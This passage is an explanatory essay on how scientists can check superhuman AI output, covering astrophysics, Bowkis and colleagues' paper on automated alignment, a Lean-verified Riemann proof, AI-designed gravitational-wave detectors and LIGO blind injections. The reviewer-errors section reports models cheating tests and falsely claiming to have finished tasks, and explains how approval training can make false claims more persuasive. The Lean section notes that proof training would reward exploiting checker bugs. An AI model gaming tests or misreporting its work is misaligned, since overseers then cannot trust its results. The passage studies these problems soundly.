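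Of the ways people judge experts, checking their track records would work best for an AI far smarter than humans. Goldman points out that people can often judge a prediction afterwards even if they couldn't have judged it in advance. Only someone with astronomical knowledge can calculate when an eclipse will be visible from a particular town, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. An AI could quickly build a long record of such predictions. The record would directly support its answers only on questions that people can eventually settle by observation, and people would want to rely on the AI for other questions too.

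A later objection to Goldman is that novices need expertise to apply his criteria well. For instance, someone who relies on a track record has to decide which earlier problems resemble the new one. Professional astronomers can usually do this for a colleague, but they might not know whether a new problem is like the ones a superhuman system has already solved.

### What makes astrophysics hard to check

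Astronomers, as Hogg explains, have no controlled experiments. A chemist who doubts a colleague's result can repeat the experiment and leave out one ingredient, but astronomers can work only with the light that happened to enter their telescopes while the shutters were open.

Some observations can't be repeated. A supernova explodes once, so an astronomer who doubts the measurements from its first night usually can't take them again. One rare exception was a supernova that reappeared in 2015 because the gravity of a galaxy cluster had sent some of its light along a longer route. Hogg's other example is the smallest planets with the longest orbits that NASA's Kepler space telescope found. Such a planet dims its star very slightly and rarely, and he thinks independent confirmation would take another mission like Kepler.

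For this reason, Hogg writes, astronomers confirm many measurements partly or mainly by inspecting the data and code behind them. They look for mistakes in the statistics, optics or applied mathematics, all of which people have tested elsewhere. If a superhuman system's analysis were too hard to follow, astronomers would lose their main check on the observations they couldn't repeat.

In Hogg's view, astrophysics has almost no practical use, which also makes its results harder to check. If biologists are wrong about how two proteins interact, a drug based on their result will fail. If economists are wrong about how inflation affects unemployment, a central bank that follows their advice will miss its target. In both fields, people who only want to use the results end up testing them. Hogg argues that nobody tests astrophysics in this way, so a wrong result can go uncorrected and lead to more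 wrong results.

Physics as a whole has a better record. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count it among the fields where hypotheses are easy to test and repeated work has corrected errors of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

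Hogg's account is compatible with this, because Michelson and Morley worked in a laboratory and could turn their apparatus and measure again. Astronomers can also check some claims more easily than others. Each supernova happens only once, but astronomers observe thousands of them, so they can test a claim about all supernovae of one type far better than a claim about what happened inside one of them. Hogg's argument is therefore strongest for rare objects and single events.

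No researcher can check everything. Hogg points out that astronomers have to trust their co-authors, their instruments and most of the papers they read. They must cite relevant work, but they can't cite work they don't trust. So if much of the literature became untrustworthy, they would have to check an enormous amount of it, perhaps more than they could keep up with.

This trust depends partly on people being responsible for their work. The developers of astropy, a software library that many astronomers use, have careers and reputations that would suffer if it were badly wrong, and a language model has neither. If someone later asks a model why it made a choice, it can only reconstruct a reason, because it has no memory of making it. Current models also give different answers to the same request, and their developers keep changing them, so a reader often can't rerun the original analysis.

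In one reported case, two chatbots wrote a physics draft in a few hours, and people then spent weeks checking it. A group that needs two weeks to check each draft can check 26 a year. If a system produces one draft a day, the group will have to ignore the other 339 or accept them unchecked. The people in the reported case could follow the draft, so they lacked time rather than ability. Work beyond their ability would have taken even longer to check, if they could have checked it at all.

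### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers could cope with many mistakes of the kinds they usually notice, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect less noticeable ones. They examine a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. They mainly argue that the agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none were trying to sabotage the work.

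Some tasks are "crisp", such as proving a theorem, while others are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear standard of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but make systematic errors on others. Astrophysics has tasks of all these kinds. Evaluating an integral is crisp, while deciding whether a faint, unexplained signal is a discovery or a detector fault can be fuzzy and very hard to judge.

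Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors on the hardest fuzzy tasks to be more difficult to find than a person's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining errors may be ones that people don't make. For example, an AI agent testing whether another model is plotting against its users might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Other errors could be in arguments that use concepts people don't have.

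The paper supports this with arguments and examples, but does not measure how often such errors get past expert reviewers. It cites figures for current models on programming tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues grant that people can catch many such errors fairly easily at present.

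An invented example shows how much the reviewers' blind spots matter. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. Reviewers accept 95 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. The developers then train the AI to win the reviewers' approval, which raises the share of false claims that reviewers accept to 80 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
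|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 855 | 855 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 80 |
| All claims accepted | 875 | 935 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Without any review, 10 per cent of the claims would be false, so after the training the review achieves very little. The reviewers would also have no sign that anything was wrong. They would be accepting more claims than before and might conclude that the system had improved.

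The result depends heavily on how many claims are false to begin with. If half of them were, as might happen on very hard questions, the false share of accepted claims would rise from 17 to 46 per cent. The increase from 20 to 80 per cent is also much larger than any that Wen and colleagues measured. They found a rise of about 24 percentage points on reading questions, which would make 4.9 per cent of accepted claims false in the original example.

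Training against reviewers could also do some good. Suppose it corrected the 80 false claims that the reviewers would have rejected and left only the 20 they would have accepted. There would then be 980 true claims, of which they would accept 931, and 2.1 per cent of the accepted claims would be false, slightly less than before. The reviewers would be unable to see any of the remaining errors, but there would be no more of these than at the start. Training therefore helps if it corrects false claims, but not if it only makes them more convincing, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues.

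Adding a second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. In the original example, if two independent reviewers both had to approve a claim, they would let through only 4 of the 100 false claims, along with about 812 of the true ones. The share of approved claims that are false would fall to 0.5 per cent. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same false claims as the first, all 20 would still get through.

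Bowkis and colleagues see the same danger in the research itself, because AI agents that share training data, training methods and internal settings are likely to share mistakes too. They imagine ten studies that each suggest a new model is safe. Together the studies look like strong evidence, but they could all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave. In cosmology, ten AI analyses might agree on how fast the universe is expanding because they all made the same error about the true brightness of a type of exploding star.

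People share assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases among the causes of the problem. AI could make the problem worse because one company's system might do the work of thousands of researchers who would otherwise have trained in different places and disagreed with one another.

Bowkis and colleagues worry especially about safety research because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Astronomers would usually have more time to find a mistake. A false theory of dark matter might waste decades of work and the cost of several telescopes, but astronomers could still abandon it if a later observation contradicted it.

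## What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Mathematicians can use a computer program to check every step of reasoning that nobody has followed. In November 2026 they did this for the best-known open problem in their field.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A day later Lean's maintainers certified the proof as correct, although no one, including Alpöge, understood all of it.

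### The hypothesis and the proof

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. If Riemann was right, the estimate for the primes up to x is off by at most √x · ln x / (8π), once x is above a few thousand. For x equal to a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, and there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion.

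Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November. In his note, Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a method related to one Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. He also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof relies on. For the parts Claude worked out, he paraphrases a machine-written summary and warns that it might make no sense.

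### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. A small example is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Then

n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

which has the required form. A person sees at a glance that the algebra is right, but Lean needs a rule for every rearrangement. The user types a short command, and a large part of Lean expands it into elementary steps. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business. A bug in the large part does no harm as long as the kernel catches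 the faulty steps it produces.

The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof. This was useful in Alpöge's case because Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq that same week and stood to gain from a spectacular result. Someone judging a human expert would have to consider such an interest, but it doesn't affect whether one step of a proof follows from the one before.

### What the Lean community certified

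On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The developers and users of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered them for the Riemann proof in a joint statement on 21 November. Two organisations endorsed it: the Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their answers in full:

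1. **Is the statement correct?** Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file of elementary steps.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** The community copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
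4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, some of them in different programming languages, accepted it.

The statement of 21 November certifies only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same prediction for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …, which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave 3. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked this part separately. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), his checks cover all Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. The generalised hypothesis therefore has strong independent support in this narrower form.

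### What people still have to trust

People can rely on the result without reading 17 million lines, because the kernel checks every step of the proof. They still need to be right about the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the checking program.

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person has to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the original problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. The proof passed when mathematicians ran checkers they had built themselves, but according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, they were still arguing about whether it answered the original question.

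The Riemann hypothesis was easier to judge because its formal statement fits on one line. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The American Institute of Mathematics has the same line in a file of open problems, followed by "sorry", which Lean users write where a proof is missing.

Definitions can go wrong in less obvious ways. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so 1/0 equals 0, and so does 3 − 5 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers. Someone who forgets these conventions when translating a conjecture may prove an easier claim. For example, the zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Mathlib assigns it an ordinary value there, so the formal statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described these definitions more than a year before Alpöge's announcement,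 so nobody chose them to suit his proof. Mathematicians have since used the proof to derive concrete facts about primes in Lean, and their attempts would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong.

Mathlib rests on three axioms that mathematicians use routinely. One of them allows picking an element from any non-empty collection. An author can assume what needs proving by adding further axioms, but Lean will list the axioms a proof uses on request, and Sutherland found only the standard three. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof to a wider family of functions. Its version has three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems that nobody has formalised. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles, but someone still has to compare those axioms with the published theorems.

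Finally, readers must trust the checking program, and Lean has had bugs. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean displayed as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug that allowed this affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A human author is unlikely to hit on such a bug by accident. But developers often train AI systems to produce proofs that Lean accepts, and that training would reward a system for using any bug it found.

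The number of separate checkers matters because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another that different people wrote in a different programming language. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so the community gave the checkers only a copy of the finished proof that couldn't run anything.

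Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. It could also fail if the statement were wrong, but that is very unlikely in this case. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at roughly zero.

### How long it would take to read

At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read the seventeen million lines of the original code. The program con-leche checked the proof in a little over three minutes.

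Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Many news outlets repeated the figure, but he later said he had been joking and apologised, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on Techno-Science. He also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the longer version would take about five months to read and the compact one just over five weeks. Shortening a proof this way is fairly safe because the kernel rejects the proof if a cut removes something essential. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact version and found no errors.

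People can read every line of a Lean proof and still not see why it works, so mathematicians began writing explanations. Rubinstein's had reached 265 pages by 22 November and was incomplete. Two others are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long, but AI did much of the writing and no independent person has reviewed either in full. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the central argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes it as the first accessible account of the argument's logic.

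One of the main ideas is fairly simple. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very high powers, and limits how large they can be. These two requirements conflict, much as a whole number above zero can't be both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000. The proof uses this conflict to obtain its bounds on the primes.

The explanations are less certain than the code, because an author could misdescribe a step that Lean checked correctly. A reader would then understand an argument slightly different from the verified one. Still, the first release was unreadable largely because it was a bloated first draft, so its 17 million lines are weaker evidence than they seem that AI has produced mathematics beyond human understanding.

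### An older argument about unreadable proofs

Mathematicians argued about proofs nobody could read long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Alfred Kempe had wrongly claimed to have proved a century earlier. They reduced all possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking them.

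The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician had read the whole proof and seen that each step followed. People who accepted it were relying on evidence that the computer had worked properly, as physicists rely on evidence about their instruments. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant broadening the idea of proof to include a kind of experiment.

Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying a proof is how people check whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. This seems right, but Tymoczko's point about evidence still holds. Anyone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of Alpöge's code is relying on facts about computers. But trusting an ordinary proof means relying on facts about the people who read it, and Kempe's readers took eleven years to notice his mistake.

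Proof assistants have since provided much better evidence that computers can check proofs reliably. Appel and Haken wrote their program for one problem, so it had no track record on others. A proof assistant's kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and mathematicians use the same one for thousands of theorems. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that a proof assistant had checked in full, including the part that Appel and Haken had left to their program.

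The Kepler conjecture had a similar history. It states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales wanted to remove the doubt, so in 2003 he launched Flyspeck, a project to formalise the proof. The project finished doing so in 2014.

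That took eleven years. According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, a task for which Buzzard had planned a five-year project. Formal checking once took too much work for all but a few famous results, and AI is now removing that obstacle.

In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a formal check of a theorem about which he had "some small lingering doubts". A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Johan Commelin's team confirmed the theorem and simplified its proof without fully understanding it. Scholze and his co-author had at least written a version of the proof that specialists could read.

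### How mathematicians reacted

Before the certification, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thought the proof was 98 to 99 per cent likely to be correct. His main caution was that someone had to confirm that it proved the intended hypothesis. Afterwards he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understood it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's complaint that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

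Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an incomplete proof of his own on the same day, after nearly twelve years of work without AI. Conrad considers Masullo's draft of about 940 pages credible, though Masullo says it is far from ready.

Masullo can presumably explain his argument, but other mathematicians may need months or years to find out whether it is right. It took them a day to find out whether Alpöge's proof was right, even though he couldn't explain all of it. Conrad's criticism is reasonable if an author owes readers an explanation. But releasing the code early let other people start shortening and explaining the proof within days, and Alpöge had said he intended to learn the argument and write it up properly.

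The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute drew up its rules before AI. The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

### OpenAI's October claims

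The Riemann proof was unusually easy to certify because all of it was in Lean and its statement was already in Mathlib. In October 2026 OpenAI had released about 720 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, but only some came with formal proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. The blogger Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and found them internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them. His check doesn't establish that each formal statement matches the claim in its manuscript.

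Without a formal proof, specialists have to check a manuscript by reading it. If each took two weeks, 700 manuscripts would take one specialist 1,400 weeks, or about 28 years. One of OpenAI's results concerned regions where the zeta function is never zero. The Riemann proof has since shown that the function has no zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, so any such claim about that area is true even if OpenAI's own argument for it fails.

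OpenAI also claimed that month to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain problems are. The standard example is deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can be made so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the choices. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the best known methods take roughly 1.31ⁿ. According to the hypothesis, no method can always do better than cⁿ, for some fixed number c greater than 1. To refute it, OpenAI would have to show that for every such c, however close to 1, some method always does better than cⁿ. This would not prove that P equals NP, because the methods could still take far more than polynomial time.

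A formal statement of this claim is harder to judge than the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it has to define "method" and "step", and a mistake in either definition could make the claim much easier to prove.

### From theorems to the universe

Physicists have formalised only a small part of their subject. One of the main efforts is a Lean library that Joseph Tooby-Smith began for high-energy physics in 2024, first called HepLean and later PhysLean. It covers topics such as Maxwell's equations, simple quantum systems and the Higgs field. In 2026 Tooby-Smith reported that formalising a widely cited 2006 paper on a theory with two Higgs fields had exposed an error in its main theorem. Physicists had used the paper for twenty years, so formal checking can find mistakes that they miss.

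Extending this to astrophysics would be difficult because astrophysicists routinely treat a star as a perfect sphere or drop a term because it is small. Lean can check such a step only if someone states a limit on the resulting error and proves that it holds. For many simulations of galaxies, nobody knows how to do this.

Even a complete formal proof would establish only what follows from a theory's assumptions. A nineteenth-century astronomer with Lean could have proved how Mercury should move under Newton's law, but the planet's actual orbit is slightly different. In the 1960s Hawking proved that an expanding universe must have begun in a singularity, where general relativity breaks down. He assumed that the theory was right and that gravity always pulls matter together. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, so the second assumption doesn't hold today. Many cosmologists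 think it also failed in the first moments of the universe, when it matters most to the proof. Hawking's theorem is still valid, but it can't settle how the universe began.

Suppose a superhuman system claimed that dark matter causes the excess gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way. Lean could check that a particular theory of dark matter implies gamma rays of the observed energies, and perhaps that the statistical method has the properties the system claims for it. Lean could not check that the telescope was working, or that the rays don't come from fast-spinning neutron stars instead.

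*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A computer checked that proof in minutes, but a test of the dark matter claim might have to wait for a telescope that nobody has built.

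## How can claims about the universe be tested without following the reasoning?

An astronomer can test a theory without following its reasoning if they can check one of its predictions with an instrument. Most astronomers in the 1910s couldn't follow the mathematics of general relativity, but they could still test its prediction about starlight.

### Mercury and the eclipse

Einstein first tried the theory on the excess swivel of Mercury's orbit, which is about 43 arcseconds a century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) General relativity implies that

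extra swivel per orbit, in radians = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. This comes to about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. But he knew what answer he needed. A theoretical physicist writing for Science 2.0 therefore calls the result a postdiction, though a very good one, and says physicists still wanted a real prediction.

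General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a Newtonian estimate gives. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun from Príncipe, off the African coast, and from Sobral in Brazil. They compared these photographs with others of the same stars taken when the Sun was elsewhere in the sky. They had to measure how far the stars had shifted with great care, but they didn't need to understand curved space-time to do it.

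The Príncipe photographs gave 1.61 arcseconds and the best Sobral ones 1.98. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers discounted that result because the images were out of focus, probably due to the Sun's heat distorting a mirror. Even this simple test needed people who understood telescopes, and a sceptic could have accused them of discarding an inconvenient result. Later observations with better instruments confirmed Einstein's value many times.

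If an AI produced a theory that matched a known measurement, the match would be weaker evidence than Einstein's was. The Science 2.0 physicist would want to know whether the measurement was in the training data, whether the developers had used it to improve the model, and how many theories they had tried before publishing one. The number matters because a machine can try so many. If it generated 1,000 wrong theories and each had a 1 per cent chance of matching the measurement, about ten would match. A better test is for the developers to publish one numerical prediction, or a few, with uncertainties, before anyone has the data. If they published a thousand different predictions, one would probably be right by luck.

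### Detectors that a program designed

People can sometimes test a machine's proposal by calculation before they build anything. LIGO, the American observatory that made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, sends laser light down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, and recombines the returning beams. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which puts the beams slightly out of step. Human physicists designed this layout, and *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program, Urania, that searches for better ones.

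Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to examine one by one. The team therefore began with a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through might as well not be there, so the program can remove a mirror by gradually making it transparent. Choosing a layout then becomes a matter of adjusting a list of numbers, up to 187 of them for a three-by-three grid. The search works as follows:

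1. Urania fills a pool with thousands of starting designs, many of them random.
2. It picks designs from the pool, favouring the better ones, and changes their settings slightly at random.
3. A physics simulator called Finesse calculates how sensitive each design is at 100 different frequencies. Urania adjusts the settings in whichever direction improves the result, with penalties for putting too much laser power through a component.
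4. If the adjusted design is better, it replaces the one it came from.
5. Meanwhile, another procedure strips out parts that make no difference and adds the simpler designs to the pool.

This took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor. Krenn and colleagues used LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, as the human baseline. They had a computer optimise more than 50 of its settings for each type of signal, so any design that beat it had to have a better layout.

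| Target | Frequencies | Designs that beat the baseline | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use, including black hole mergers | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| The aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

The paper gives the number of designs as 50, but its breakdown adds up to 59. The average gain in sensitivity over each range is smaller than the largest gain, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron star mergers. Even so, a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can observe events 4.1 times as far away, and therefore covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³). A later abstract of *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* gives a lower figure of "up to 50-fold".

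Obtaining these figures didn't require knowing why a design worked, because Finesse applies the known laws of optics to any arrangement of mirrors and lasers, whoever or whatever proposed it. Another physicist could enter the same design into Finesse and get the same sensitivity curve.

The figures are only as reliable as the simulated test. When Krenn and colleagues calculated the sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Such a detector would score well but be nearly useless. Urania has no aims and simply kept whatever scored best, and the test did not cover the frequencies in between.

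The simulation also left out some physical problems. The simplified designs turned out to have far too much noise from heat in the mirror coatings, so the team had to optimise them again with longer distances between the mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's research group, lists effects still missing from the simulation, such as the difficulty of keeping the mirrors aligned, and says that including them might change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would have to reflect the intended share of light to within about 0.1 per cent. According to Space.com's *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing observatories, but only after successful testing.

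When the researchers later tried to understand the designs, they found that most of those they examined send laser light into each arm from the side, instead of splitting one beam at the corner. Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, had proposed something similar decades earlier. But many of the other tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

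The team made a simpler version of the neutron star design that has half the sensitivity. By the same cube rule, it could observe only an eighth of the volume. The simpler version would be easier to build and explain, but if engineers could build both, insisting on the one that people understand would mean missing seven of every eight events the original could detect.

Krenn and colleagues expect their approach to work for problems with a huge number of possibilities, a clear measure of success and a reliable, reasonably fast simulator. Speed and reliability can conflict. Urania's three creators and colleagues later trained neural networks to replace much of the slow simulation (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*). A search could exploit errors in these networks as easily as it exploited the gaps between frequencies, so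 anyone using them should run the final design through the original simulator.

### A network that needed only one galaxy

Physicists can simulate mirrors far more reliably than galaxies. A simulation that covers millions of light years can't follow individual stars, so its programmers add approximate rules for how black holes and exploding stars heat and expel gas. Different groups use different rules, and nobody knows which are most accurate.

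*Cosmology with one galaxy?* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used two sets of such simulations, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, to test whether a neural network could estimate a universe's density of matter from a single galaxy. Cosmologists normally estimate this density from the way matter is spread over enormous distances. They express it as Ωm, roughly the share of the universe's total energy that is in the form of matter. Ωm is about 0.3 in the real universe, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across the 1,000 small universes in each set.

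They trained the network on 850 of the IllustrisTNG universes, giving it 17 properties of each galaxy, such as the mass of its stars and how fast matter orbits in it. They used another 100 universes to tune the network and kept 50 for the final test, so none of the test galaxies were used in training. On those galaxies, the network estimated Ωm with an average stated uncertainty of 10.5 per cent and a typical error of 0.034.

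A network trained on IllustrisTNG gave wrong estimates for most of the universes when it was tested on galaxies from SIMBA. A network trained on SIMBA did well on SIMBA but failed on IllustrisTNG. Using only three properties of each galaxy didn't help. The team thinks the two sets of rules produce such different galaxies that each network was working outside the range it had learned.

The network would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on the 50 reserved universes. Those universes were new to it, but they followed the same rules as its training data. Real galaxies don't follow those rules exactly, so the result would be very weak evidence of how well the network would do on them.

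The team also tried to find out what the network relied on, but the explanation they tested was at best incomplete. Galaxies in a universe with more matter tend to contain more dark matter, which makes things orbit faster. The network might therefore have combined orbital speed with the mass of the stars, and used the other properties only to correct for the effects of exploding stars and black holes. To test this, the team trained another network on the speed, the mass and the true strength of those effects. It did 91 per cent worse than the original.

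A follow-up with the same main title, *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2023), reached about 10 per cent precision on a third set of simulations, ASTRID, which uses different rules again. This makes the connection less likely to be a quirk of one program. But a network trained afresh on each set can learn that set's peculiarities, so success on all three doesn't mean one network would work everywhere.

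*Cosmology with one galaxy* (2026) replaced the network with short formulas that relate Ωm to a galaxy's properties. It says that physicists still don't fully understand the physical reason for the connection, and that this has limited acceptance of the connection. With a short formula, physicists can at least ask what each term means and which term fails in another simulation.

### LIGO's fake signal

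Simulations have answer keys because people choose what goes into them. Real observations usually have none, but LIGO's physicists found a way to create one for part of their data. In a blind injection, a few people secretly add a fake signal to see whether everyone else can find it and describe it correctly. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, and Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe the best-known case:

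1. Everyone in LIGO and its European partner Virgo knew that a small team, sworn to silence, might add fake signals to the data. Only that team knew whether it had done so, and when.
2. In September 2010 the team moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the waves from two dense objects, such as black holes or neutron stars, spiralling into each other.
3. The analysts found a strong signal. They nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. Nearly all of them soon agreed that it was either genuine or a blind injection, but they couldn't tell which.
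4. They spent months estimating the objects' properties and preparing a paper, as they would have done for a real discovery.
5. In March 2011, at a meeting of the collaboration, the secret team opened "the envelope" and revealed that the signal was fake. Once the analysts removed it, they had no gravitational waves left.
6. The analysts compared their estimates with the values the team had used. Some puzzles in the estimates turned out to come from slightly out-of-date software that the team had used to create the fake.

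The analysis was therefore good enough to expose a mistake in the exercise's answer key. Because the team had physically moved the mirrors, the exercise tested the instruments, the software and the physicists' judgement together.

*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier exercise in which a routine check on data quality rejected a fake merger that coincided with strong ground vibrations at LIGO's Livingston site. The physicists might have lost a real signal in the same way.

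The people who inject a signal don't need to understand the analysis they are testing. They could test an AI in the same way even if nobody could follow its methods, provided it had no access to the records of how the mirrors had moved. But they need to know what the signal should look like. They can't use this test to find out whether an AI would recognise a kind of object nobody has imagined, or mistake a new kind of detector fault for a discovery.

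### What 300 successes would establish

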